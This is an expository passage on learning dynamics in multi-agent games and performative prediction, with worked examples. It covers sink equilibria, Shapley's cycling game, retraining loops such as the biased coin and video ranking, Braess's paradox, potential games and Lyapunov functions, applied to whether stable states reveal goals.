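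They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, unless finding equilibria turns out to be easy. The conjecture is open, and they show that one common method of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and only queries its steps, is unlikely to settle it. Pricing programs have to compute their steps quickly, and nobody has yet found a quick rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium, so the official has no general guarantee that the programs will reach one.

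They may still reach it in her market. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games without ties that have a *pure* Nash equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. When there are many more players than options per player, nearly all such games have a chain of best replies from any combination of choices that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. In those games, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one. In each period, every player either switches to the best reply or, with some fixed probability, does nothing. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it covers only deterministic rules, and the pauses here are random.

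Johnston and colleagues do not address how long convergence takes, which could matter more to the official than whether it happens. Her market also differs from the games they study, since it has two players with perhaps hundreds of prices each. They report that with a fixed number of players and a growing number of options, the share of games with this property stays below one.

### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

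Without a guarantee, the official could list the places where play might settle. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys a tool for doing this that needs only each player's ranking of the options, not the payoffs. A *preference graph* has one point for every combination of choices. An arrow joins two combinations that differ in a single player's choice and points to the one that player prefers. If the player ranks them equally, there is an arrow in each direction.

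In matching pennies, the four combinations form a cycle. From (heads, heads) the second player would switch to tails, and from (heads, tails) the first would switch to tails. From (tails, tails) the second would switch to heads, and from (tails, heads) the first would switch to heads.

Now suppose that each player may also stay at home. If both do, neither gains or loses money. If only one does, each player pays a £2 fine.

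| First player, second player | Who would rather switch, and to what |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Second player, to tails |
| Heads, tails | First player, to tails |
| Tails, tails | Second player, to heads |
| Tails, heads | First player, to heads |
| Home, home | Nobody |
| One at home, the other playing | The one at home, to heads or tails; the one playing, to home |

A *sink equilibrium* is a set of combinations that can all reach each other by following arrows, and from which no arrow leads out. This game has two sink equilibria, the ring of four and (home, home) by itself. A sink equilibrium with only one member is always a pure Nash equilibrium. When the graph has no loops, every sink equilibrium has only one member, and the game is an *ordinal potential game*, a type closely related to the potential games discussed later.

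The list of Nash equilibria is different. It includes (home, home), the fifty-fifty mix of heads and tails, and a third equilibrium in which each player stays at home half the time and otherwise plays heads and tails equally often.

Under the replicator dynamic, this example has two attractors. One is (home, home), and the other is the set of all mixes in which both players use only heads and tails. Within that set, play circles the fifty-fifty mix as before. Biggar and Shames report that when a sink equilibrium contains every combination of some subset of the players' options, as the ring does, the mixes of those options always form an attractor. The starting point determines which attractor play reaches.

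Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every zero-sum game has exactly one attractor. It consists of all the mixes that use only combinations from the game's single sink equilibrium. Payoffs affect the attractor only through how the players rank their options. In one of the paper's examples, raising a payoff from 3 to 4 changes which options the Nash equilibrium uses but leaves the attractor unchanged. This helps an observer who can work out which of two prices a shop prefers but not by how much.

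For games in general, every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a finite game has finitely many attractors. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) gives counterexamples to the conjecture that each attractor contains exactly one. Play can leave a sink equilibrium under the replicator dynamic because all the players shift their probabilities at once, while the arrows that define a sink equilibrium describe one player changing at a time.

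One of their counterexamples contains a smaller game with three players and two options each. If all three give their second option the same probability w, the replicator dynamic reduces to

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

This is zero at w = 0, ½ and 1 and positive everywhere else between 0 and 1. So play that starts just above 0 climbs towards ½, and any push past ½ sends it on to 1. No path of arrows in the smaller game leads from the combination at 0 to the combination at 1. In the full game the two combinations lie in different sink equilibria, but any attractor that contains the one at 0 must also contain the one at 1.

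Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which sink equilibria do match the attractors of a two-player game. It applies to every set of four combinations, formed from two options for each player, in which exactly three belong to the sink equilibrium. The players' gains from moving from the combination diagonally opposite the one outside the equilibrium to its two neighbours in the set must not outweigh their gains from moving the other way. The condition is quick to check because it involves only four combinations at a time.

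### Loops that play settles into

The six-step loop in Shapley's game is a sink equilibrium. In 2026 Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that any loop of this kind is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, for any number of players and regardless of the exact payoffs. For other loops, they give a test that uses a continuous version of fictitious play.

In this version, each player totals what every option would have earned so far and plays the one with the highest total. Between switches, the totals grow at constant rates, so multiplying the totals at one switch by a fixed matrix gives the totals at the next. The product of these matrices over a whole loop turns the totals at the start of one loop into the totals at the start of the next.

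Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that, a few borderline cases aside, a loop is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when this matrix meets two conditions. First, one real eigenvalue must be greater than 1 and larger in magnitude than all the others. Its eigenvector is a set of totals that a lap multiplies by the eigenvalue, without changing their proportions. Second, players who start with those totals must follow the loop and spend some time at every stop. "Stable" here means that play settles into the loop from some region of starting points. This is weaker than being an attractor, because play from other starts very near the loop may still leave it.

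In matching pennies, the totals return to exactly the same values after each lap, so the eigenvalue is 1. There are loops of every size, and none attracts its neighbours. In the version of Shapley's game described earlier, each stop lasts as long as the stop just before it and the stop three before it combined, so the stops lengthen by a factor r that satisfies r³ = r² + 1, about 1.47. A lap has six stops, so the eigenvalue is r⁶, about 9.9. If the first lap takes 10 rounds, the fifth takes nearly 100,000.

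An observer could easily mistake one of these stops for a stable state. By the time any stop ends, it has taken up nearly a third of all the rounds played so far. She might check the last quarter of a very long run, see no change, and report that the players had converged. Looking at average play wouldn't help her either. In two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every option, the average settles at the equilibrium when the loop has four steps, as in matching pennies, but not when it has more. In Shapley's game the average keeps cycling too.

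### Running the agents and checking the result

The most direct method is for the official to run copies of the two programs against each other. She should use their real step sizes and stored numbers, because closely related rules can behave differently in the same game, as they do in matching pennies. She should start the programs from many states, including high and low prices, states near any equilibrium she has calculated, and states in which some prices are almost never chosen. If both programs start in exactly the same state, they may stay in step in a way that a tiny difference would disrupt.

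She can't know in advance how long a run should be, but she can keep doubling it and see whether the answer changes. In Shapley's game, a doubled run always includes at least one more switch, whereas the last quarter of a run may include none. For each run she should record the last state, the average, and how often each pair of choices occurred. In Shapley's loop each player uses all three choices, but three of the nine possible pairs never occur, and separate averages for the two players would not show this.

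To look for a cycle, she checks whether the full state comes close to an earlier one and whether the same sequence then follows. She should compare the order of events as well as their timing, because each pass through the cycle can take longer than the last. To look for chaos, she runs the programs twice from starts that differ only in, for example, the ninth decimal place. In a regular cycle, the two runs stay close for a long time. In a chaotic system, the gap between them grows by a roughly constant factor per round until the runs no longer resemble each other day by day. She then can't forecast the price on a given date, but she may still be able to say which prices occur and how often.

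A result is suspect if the average has settled but the last state still differs from run to run, or if the answer changes with the length of the run or a slightly different step size. Programs that shrink their step size on a schedule, or gradually stop trying new prices, will come to rest wherever they happen to be. One way to check is to restore the original setting at the final state and see whether they start moving again.

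Rounding can also make play appear to settle when it should keep moving. On a loop like Shapley's, the probabilities of unused options become so small that a computer may store them as zero. Neither the replicator dynamic nor multiplicative weights can raise a probability from zero, so play stays at a point it should have left. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this.

She should also check whether either shop could do better by changing its price once prices seem to have settled. If one could, the run may have been too short, or a rounding error may have frozen the prices. The result may also be sound, since learning programs can abandon a profitable option, as the trading programs did.

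A run can differ from the theory's prediction without containing a mistake. Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2025 paper includes a game with two options for one player and three for the other, in which every start that gives all the options some probability leads to play that uses only four of the six combinations. But the game's only attractor is the whole space of mixes, because play can start arbitrarily close to those four combinations and still move far away before it returns. If the official sees play move far away after a small push, she should keep the run going before deciding that the programs have left for good.

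## Retraining loops and performatively stable points

In the last section's games, each player learned from what the other did. A program can also learn from data that it helped to produce. Suppose a kettle shop uses a program to forecast next month's sales, and the manager puts more kettles in the window when the forecast is high, so more kettles sell. At the end of the month, the shop retrains the program on those sales, and the new forecast affects the following month's sales.

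*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they predict. Its main example is a bank that charges high interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one.

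### The stable point and the optimum

Let θ be the numbers that determine a model's predictions. The *distribution map*, D, gives the data that people produce while the model with a given θ is in use. Perdomo and colleagues assume that this data depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

Their name for retraining over and over is *repeated risk minimisation*. At each step the developer collects data from D(θ), finds the model with the lowest average loss on them and deploys it, which means putting it into use. (A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction was from the outcome.)

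θ(next) = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)

A *performatively stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, i.e. a fixed point of the loop. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest *deployed loss*, which is a model's average loss on the data that results from deploying it.

A performatively stable model and a performatively optimal model are each best in a different comparison. To check that a model is stable, you collect the data it produces and see whether any other model fits those data better. To check that it is optimal, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, you would have to know how every other model performs on the data that model would itself produce. Retraining only uses data from models already deployed, so it does not make the second comparison.

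### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Before each toss, the model receives a mark X, which is +1 or −1, and predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The real chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

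Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. The best prediction on any set of data is the real chance of heads, so retraining follows the rule

θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.25θ

Retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267. At that point, when X is +1, the model predicts a 76.7% chance of heads, and heads comes up 76.7% of the time.

The deployed loss works out at 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. A model at 0.4 predicts heads 90% of the time when X is +1, although the real chance is only 80%. Its forecast is ten points out, but its boldness has made the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. (If heads stood for a default and X = +1 marked the riskier borrowers, the optimal model would overstate their risk and drive more of them to default. A low deployed loss needn't be good for anyone else.)

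Now start the loop at the optimum and let it run.

| Model in use (θ) | Its loss on the previous model's data | Its loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (starting model) | 0.1700 |
| 0.3 | 0.1600 | 0.1750 |
| 0.275 | 0.1744 | 0.1778 |
| 0.269 | 0.1778 | 0.1786 |
| 0.267 (limit) | 0.1789 | 0.1789 |

Retraining on the data from 0.4 cuts the loss on those data from 0.170 to 0.160. But the new model's forecasts are more cautious, which makes the coin less lopsided, and the loss on the new data is 0.175. The same thing happens at every later step, by smaller amounts. Because the data change between steps, each step minimises a different loss.

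If the loop had started at θ = 0, the deployed loss would have fallen with every retraining, from 0.25 to 0.19, then 0.181, and eventually 0.179. An observer who saw only that run could reasonably have concluded that the loop pursues a low deployed loss. The run from 0.4 rules this out, because the loop moves away from the point with the lowest deployed loss and doesn't return.

### When retraining converges

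Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point from any start if ε < γ/β. The three constants measure different things.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution shifts when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

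The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or the model changes. Training follows this slope to find the best model, so β also limits how much a shift in the data can affect training.

The *strong convexity* γ is the smallest curvature of the loss as the model varies. Tilting the ground a little hardly moves the lowest point of a sharply curved valley, but it can move the lowest point of a nearly flat one a long way.

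Together they imply that if two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope by at most βεd, and so moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most ρ = εβ/γ, and the gap shrinks toward zero if ρ is below 1. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and ρ is 0.25, which is the factor in the table.

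Under a further condition on the loss, every stable point also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point changes. If θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the bound for the coin is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.133, so the bound is quite loose here, though it tightens as the model's influence shrinks.

Dropping any one of the convergence conditions can stop the loop from converging. Suppose a navigation app forecasts how clear a road will be, from 0 for jammed to 1 for empty. Drivers take the road and jam it whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and otherwise it stays empty. (Perdomo and colleagues give this example without the navigation app, using only the numbers.) No forecast is stable, and retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is a limit cycle. Every new model fits the latest data perfectly but has a loss of 1, the worst possible,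 once drivers respond to it. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.25.

Jumps like this are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a forecast can decide whether a student gets help.

### Several predictors and one shared function

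*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies what happens when several models predict the same outcome and all of them influence it. An example is hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading on their forecasts.

Each of their predictors forecasts the outcome as a weighted average of some features, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Predictor i has an influence λᵢ, which might be the fund's capital, and its forecast pushes the outcome the other way. If θᵢ is its list of weights, the outcome is

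y = (θ₀ − S)·x + noise, where S = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

Each predictor updates its weights with the multiplicative weights algorithm, using the negative of the slope of its own squared loss on the current data in place of the payoff.

If no feature merely duplicates a combination of the others, there is exactly one stable point, and it minimises the function

Φ = SᵀAS + Σ λᵢθᵢᵀAθᵢ − 2bᵀS

Here A holds the average products of the features with one another, and b holds their average products with the outcome as it would be without any predictors. No predictor computes Φ. But its slope with respect to one predictor's weights is λᵢ times the slope of that predictor's own loss, so a small enough step that lowers one predictor's loss on the current data lowers Φ too. (The next section deals with such functions in general.)

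Piliouras and Yu also prove that the stable point has the lowest total deployed loss, which the coin's stable point does not. This seems to be because their predictors shift the outcome without changing how noisy it is, so none of them can lower its loss the way the bold model of the coin does, by making the outcome easier to predict.

Under some technical conditions, the predictors end up at the minimum of Φ if their learning rates are small enough given their influence. The slope of Φ gives only the direction of descent from the current point, so a long step in that direction can overshoot the minimum and land where Φ is higher than before.

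One of their simulations shows how. There are two features with variances 3 and 7, all predictors hold the same model, and p is its weight on the first feature. Apart from a constant factor, Φ is 3p² + 7(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.7. With learning rate η and total influence L, each round changes the log odds of p by

−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)

For η = 0.05 and L = 14, the multiplier 20η(1 + L) is 15. Starting from p = 0.2, the next values are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394 and 0.985. At these five values of p, Φ without its constant is 4.60, 2.99, 2.29, 3.04 and 2.91, and its minimum is 2.10. Close to the stable point at 0.7, each round moves p to the other side and more than doubles its distance from 0.7, so the stable point is a repelling fixed point. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the distance would shrink by nearly a third each round.

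Their theorem covers models with two features and a common learning rate, again with a condition on A. For any learning rate, however small, there is a level of total influence beyond which the predictors behave chaotically. Lowering the learning rate only raises that level, and enough new funds entering the market would still push total influence past it. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting points, any two of which lead to runs that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. A randomly chosen start need not be one of them, though the simulated run from 0.2 did look chaotic.

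In the simulation, the stable point stays at 0.7 whatever L is. If the group pursued the minimum of Φ, we would expect it to adjust as more predictors joined, for example by taking smaller steps. Instead, it stops reaching the minimum, even though the minimum hasn't moved.

### Stability without a resting place

Farina and Perdomo avoid the failures of convergence by letting the developer pick a model at random from several. A learner's *regret* is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model, both measured on the data the learner collected. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. They prove that drawing at random from all the models such a learner has used gives a performatively stable mixture, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces. The result holds for any number of learners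 at once, however people respond to the predictions.

Suppose the road app's developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. In this case the mixture also approaches the lowest deployed loss. It need not do so in other cases. Farina and Perdomo report that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest deployed loss.

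The theorem's generality makes it less useful for identifying goals. Because it covers every possible response, a learner's record being stable in this sense shows only that the learner has little regret. It doesn't show that the learner stopped changing its behaviour, since a stable mixture can summarise a history that kept changing, as the fifty-fifty average does in matching pennies.

Finding even one stable model can be very hard when feedback is strong. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that if ρ may exceed 1 even by a small amount, which depends on the precision required, finding an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the model. They also show that in the worst case any method,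 including retraining, needs exponentially many retraining steps. A loop with strong feedback that quickly and reliably reaches a stable point must therefore be in an especially favourable setting.

A stable mixture of models is easier to find than a single stable model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure for finding one with relatively few deployments, which matters to a platform that can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision. If the loss meets the usual conditions and ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives one stable model. The procedure picks each deployment to narrow down where stability lies, whereas plain retraining stops at a stable point because nothing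 changes there. Stability is therefore a goal of whoever chose the procedure.

### What retraining "seeks"

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a favourable setting that may be quite common. He assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model. In his example a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and it displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If f* is a video's quality and f its current prediction, the average watch time is αf* + βf. The platform retrains with a squared loss plus a penalty δf² on large predictions, which gives

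f(next) = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

and the fixed point

f = αf*/(1 + δ − β)

The loop converges from every start if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Otherwise, it converges only if it starts at the fixed point. The coin fits this pattern once you subtract 1/2 from everything, with a signal αf* of 0.2X, a β of 0.25 and no penalty.

Developers normally add such a penalty, called *regularisation*, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it limits the model's influence on its own data. Suppose two videos have qualities of 2 minutes and 1 minute, with α = 1 and β = 3. Without a penalty, the predictions for the better video are 0, 2, 8 and 26 minutes and keep growing. With δ = 6, the loop settles at predictions of 0.5 and 0.25 minutes. Visitors then actually watch for 3.5 and 1.75 minutes, so both predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly.

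The penalised loop doesn't end at the performatively stable point of the original problem. At that point, the predicted watch times are −1 and −0.5 minutes, which are impossible and put the two videos in the wrong order. Without a penalty, the loop diverges from it.

So "seeks" in Hardt's title can't mean that retraining finds a video's true quality. Hardt says that only the direction of the signal survives, meaning the ranking of the alternatives. Even the ranking is guaranteed only if the feedback is equally strong for all items. Suppose there is no penalty, and one video has quality 2 and no feedback, while another has quality 1.5 and β = 0.5. The loop settles at 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so their ranking reverses. Hardt notes that when feedback varies in this way, the stable point need not line up with the signal.

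If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Positive feedback that is the same for every item then can't prevent convergence to the signal's direction, but it can make convergence much slower. If clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on its quality, Hardt's bound guarantees only that a measure of the remaining error shrinks by a tenth each round. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds.

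The same calculation applies to language models that developers train partly on text from earlier models. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is real text, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions, the gap shrinks roughly as t to the power −0.1 after t rounds, so shrinking it tenfold takes about ten billion rounds. With no real text, the model doesn't change, so every model is a fixed point but none is an attractor. These results assume unlimited data and exact training. Hardt cites other work in which repeated training on generated text makes models degenerate.

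### When the signal or the feedback changes

The formula for the fixed point also shows how it moves when the loop's surroundings change. If the coin's own bias μ halves to 0.1, the loop settles at 0.133 instead of 0.267. If μ stays at 0.2 and the feedback ε falls to 0.1, it settles at 0.222. Nothing pulls the model back towards 0.267 in either case. A thermostat, by contrast, has a *set point*, a temperature it maintains by adjusting its own output, so it runs the heating for longer in cold weather. The loop has no such value. The signal and the feedback determine where it settles, which fits the equilibrium view.

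Hardt proves that if the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the effect of the loop's starting point fades, even if its surroundings keep changing. If the signal and feedback repeat in a cycle, the model settles into a cycle too. For example, if μ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1 each round, the coin's model ends up alternating between 0.24 and 0.16. It doesn't reach 0.267 or 0.133, the values it would settle at if μ stayed fixed, because μ changes again first. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study loops where the data shift partly in response to the model and partly for outside reasons. They redefine stability as a target that changes over time and work out when repeated retraining keeps up with it.

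An observer can measure the feedback if conditions stay constant. The first three models in the coin's run from the optimum were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.275. The second change is a quarter of the first, so β is 0.25 and the signal is 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. The observer can then calculate the stable point without further retraining. If conditions vary, the estimate of β can be badly wrong. For example, the cycle 0.24, 0.16, 0.24 would give β = −1.

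A defender of the goal view could say that the loop's goal is to make predictions match outcomes, which fits better than a goal of reaching 0.267. When μ drops to 0.1, the forecast for X = +1 becomes ten points too high, and retraining closes the gap, as it does after a change in ε. But matching the latest data is already the stated objective of each retraining step, so there is no need to credit the loop as a whole with a further aim. The match between predictions and outcomes also depends on weak feedback. In the video example with β = 3 and no penalty, the error for the better video triples each round, from 2 minutes to 6 to 18, even though each step fits the latest data exactly. Retraining cannot detect this and change its method. A developer who noticed the growing error and raised δ above 2 would make the loop settle, but the forecasts would still be wrong, as with the two videos.

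## Objective functions that no agent holds

When Piliouras and Yu's predictors settled, they reached the lowest point of a function that none of them computed. Results like this are the best mathematical support for the view that a stable state can be a group's goal. If a group keeps lowering one quantity and stops when it can't lower it further, it behaves much like an agent whose goal is to make that quantity small. Road traffic is a good example to examine because an observer can write down the function and compare it with what each driver wants.

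### Congestion games and potential games

In 1973 Robert Rosenthal described the games that economists now call *congestion games*. Each player picks some resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose every car has a navigation program that picks the quickest route for that car, given where the others are driving. Let c(n) be the time a road takes when n cars use it. Rosenthal's function adds up, for each road, the times it would take with one car, with two cars and so on up to the number now using it:

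Φ = the sum over all roads of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)

When one car moves from a road that n cars are using to a road that m cars are using, Φ loses the term c(n), the car's travel time on the first road, and gains c(m + 1), its travel time on the second. No other term changes, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the car's travel time. The same holds when a car switches between whole routes.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. A game is a *potential game* if it has a *potential function*, one function that changes, whenever a single player switches, by exactly as much as that player's own payoff or cost. (The ordinal potential games mentioned earlier need only a function that moves in the same direction.)

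In a potential game with finitely many choices, players who switch one at a time, each to a choice that is better for them, must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. Every such switch lowers the potential function Φ, so no combination of choices can occur twice, and because there are only finitely many combinations, the switching must end. It ends only when no player can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. The players can switch in any order, and none of them needs to know that Φ exists.

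### Braess's roads

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published a puzzle about road networks in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 cars travel from Start to End, and each goes through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes.

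At equilibrium, 2,000 cars take each route and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Each narrow road adds about 20,000 to Φ and each wide road adds 90,000, for a total of 220,000. (These figures leave out a rounding term of 40 minutes at most.)

The proof depends on the cars switching one at a time. Suppose 2,100 cars go through A and 1,900 through B, so that the trips take 66 and 64 minutes. If the programs in all 2,100 cars on A react to the same traffic report and switch together, all 4,000 cars are on B and the trip takes 85 minutes. At the next report they all switch to A, and it takes 85 minutes again. Φ rises from 220,100 to 260,000, the highest value this network allows, and stays there. So whether the group acts as if it were minimising Φ depends on the timing of the switches as well as on the game.

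The city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. The first car to use it drives both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, almost 25 minutes sooner than before. Others follow, and the table shows what happens as more cars use the shortcut while the rest divide equally between the old routes.

| Cars using the shortcut | Minutes by the shortcut | Minutes by an old route | Φ | Total travel time of all cars |
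|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 208,125 | 258,750 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 197,500 | 260,000 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 180,000 | 270,000 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

The shortcut is quicker for the individual car in every row, so the cars keep switching until all 4,000 use it, and every trip now takes 80 minutes. A lone car returning to an old route would take 85 minutes, according to HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a worked example from a geometry lab in Heidelberg.

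Φ has fallen by 60,000 while total travel time has risen by 60,000. Φ therefore can't be the group's welfare, and it isn't any driver's aim either, since each driver wants a short trip and now has a longer one. Φ and total travel time differ because Φ leaves out the delay that a car causes to others. When the first car takes the shortcut, it saves 25 minutes and delays 2,000 other cars by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in all. Once 2,000 cars use the shortcut, the next one saves 15 minutes and delays the others by 30 minutes in all.

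A dispatcher who controlled all the cars and wanted the lowest total travel time would send 500 of them over the shortcut, for an average trip of 64.7 minutes. Opening a road could never raise her total, because she could leave it empty. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) states that the paradox arises only in networks whose users act independently and noncooperatively. The rise from 65 to 80 minutes is therefore good evidence that this group isn't pursuing a low total.

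When each road's travel time is a constant plus a term proportional to traffic, Φ is always between half the total travel time and the full total. The total at the lowest point of Φ is therefore at most twice the best possible total. The known limit is lower, at four thirds, and the ratio here is 1.24. The form of the road times is enough to explain why selfish traffic is never terribly wasteful on networks of this kind, so the pattern need not be a sign that traffic aims at efficiency.

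### Closing the shortcut

Suppose the city blocks the shortcut again. The cars go back to the old routes, and if they switch one at a time, they end up with 2,000 on each route and a trip of 65 minutes, which saves every driver 15 minutes. The lowest value of Φ that the cars can reach rises from 160,000 to 220,000, so an agent whose goal was a low Φ would have a reason to get the shortcut reopened. None of the programs tries to do that, since each one only picks the quickest route still open.

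This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programs can only choose routes and cannot move a barrier. A driver who could lift the barrier would do so, since the first car through saves almost 25 minutes. If she left it open, others would follow until every trip took 80 minutes again. Each driver's wish for a shorter trip is enough to predict this result, though an observer might describe it as the group restoring its old state by a new means. Evidence for the goal view would have to be behavior that this wish doesn't explain, such as a driver stopping to lift the barrier for others and then taking her usual route.

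Closing roads has sometimes improved traffic in practice. New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 and congestion in the area fell, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. Braess's mechanism could explain these improvements, but some people also stop making a trip when a road closes. The model leaves out this effect because it holds the number of cars fixed.

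A group can also end up minimising a quantity that somebody outside it cares about. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Recitation 8 notes* (2018) give an example with two roads. The first takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the second always takes one hour. Without a toll, everyone takes the first road and the average trip lasts an hour. The average would fall to 45 minutes if half the drivers took each road, and a toll on the first road that drivers value at half an hour produces that split.

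With the toll in place, the potential function is half the total travel time plus a constant. The drivers now act exactly as if they were minimising total travel time, though none of them cares about it. The aim belongs to whoever set the toll. If roadworks slowed the second road to 72 minutes, total travel time would be lowest with 60% of drivers on the first road, but the old toll would put 70% there. The drivers would not correct this themselves, so somebody would have to notice and raise the toll to 36 minutes.

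### A falling function for every stable state

A potential function is a special case of a much more common kind of function, the *Lyapunov function*, which is lowest at a particular state and falls along every path nearby. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that finding such a function proves the state is stable, so there is no need to work out the paths that lead to it. For the marble in a bowl, the marble's energy is a Lyapunov function, because friction keeps reducing it.

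The reverse question is whether every stable state has a Lyapunov function. Kellett (2015) traces the answers in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*. They concern *asymptotic stability*, which means that a system starting close to its resting state stays close and also approaches it. José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that every asymptotically stable state has a Lyapunov function if the system's rules stay fixed or change only in a repeating cycle. Mathematicians had settled most of the remaining questions for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s. Later theorems cover systems that move in steps, as the kettle market does, and attractors that are sets of states, such as a repeating loop.

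Massera's construction can be done by hand for the £11 pricing formula, which halves the shops' distance from £22 every day. If both shops start at £30, the distances are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. The sum of all the distances from today onwards is 16. Tomorrow the same sum is 8, and the day after it is 4. The sum must fall each day because the previous day's distance drops out of it.

The sum of a system's current and future distances from its resting state falls over time until the system gets there, even if the system sometimes moves away. For example, if the distances are 1, 3, 2, 1, 0, the sums are 7, 6, 3, 1, 0. Some systems approach so slowly that the distances have no finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In that case, you can shrink the small distances before adding them, for example by squaring them. Massera proved that a suitable way of shrinking them always exists.

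Some states have no Lyapunov function. In Milnor's example of a point moving round a circle, a point that starts just ahead of zero travels all the way round, so the sum is large however close to zero it starts, and the function would have to jump. Matching pennies has no such function because play loops without ever getting nearer to the equilibrium. So a Lyapunov function exists exactly when the state is asymptotically stable, and saying that one exists only restates that the system settles there and recovers from small pushes.

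The official therefore can't conclude that the two shops are pursuing £30 just because their behaviour always reduces some quantity that is lowest at £30. Such a quantity must exist if £30 is asymptotically stable, and one also exists for the marble and for the formula that brings the shops to £22. Like the constant utility function that fits any behaviour, it adds nothing to what the official already knew.

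### Functions that could turn out wrong

Some functions are more informative than this. An observer could have written them down before she saw where the system went, and this matters more than how simple they are. The sum for the pricing formula is simple, just twice the distance from £22, but it isn't informative in this way. Massera's sum is calculated from the whole path, including its end, whereas Rosenthal's Φ is calculated from only the road times and the number of cars, so the cars' behaviour could have shown it to be wrong.

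The kettle market can show a potential function to be wrong. Suppose that customers are slower to switch shops than in the earlier example. A kettle costs each shop £14, and each shop sells eight a day, plus one for every pound by which it undercuts the other and minus one for every pound by which the other undercuts it. The most profitable reply to the other shop's price is then £11 plus half that price, which is the formula again. The one-day game has a potential function, and since the shops are raising profits it goes up with each gain:

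Φ = (p₁ − 14)(8 − p₁) + (p₂ − 14)(8 − p₂) + p₁p₂

The function is highest, at 260, when both shops charge £22. It is 196 when both charge £30, although their combined profit is £256 a day at £30 and only £128 at £22. If the real programs stay at £30, they are not following daily self-interest one move at a time. The official can conclude this because the function committed her to predicting £22. She can't conclude that the pair has a goal, since £30 may still be an equilibrium of the game played over many days.

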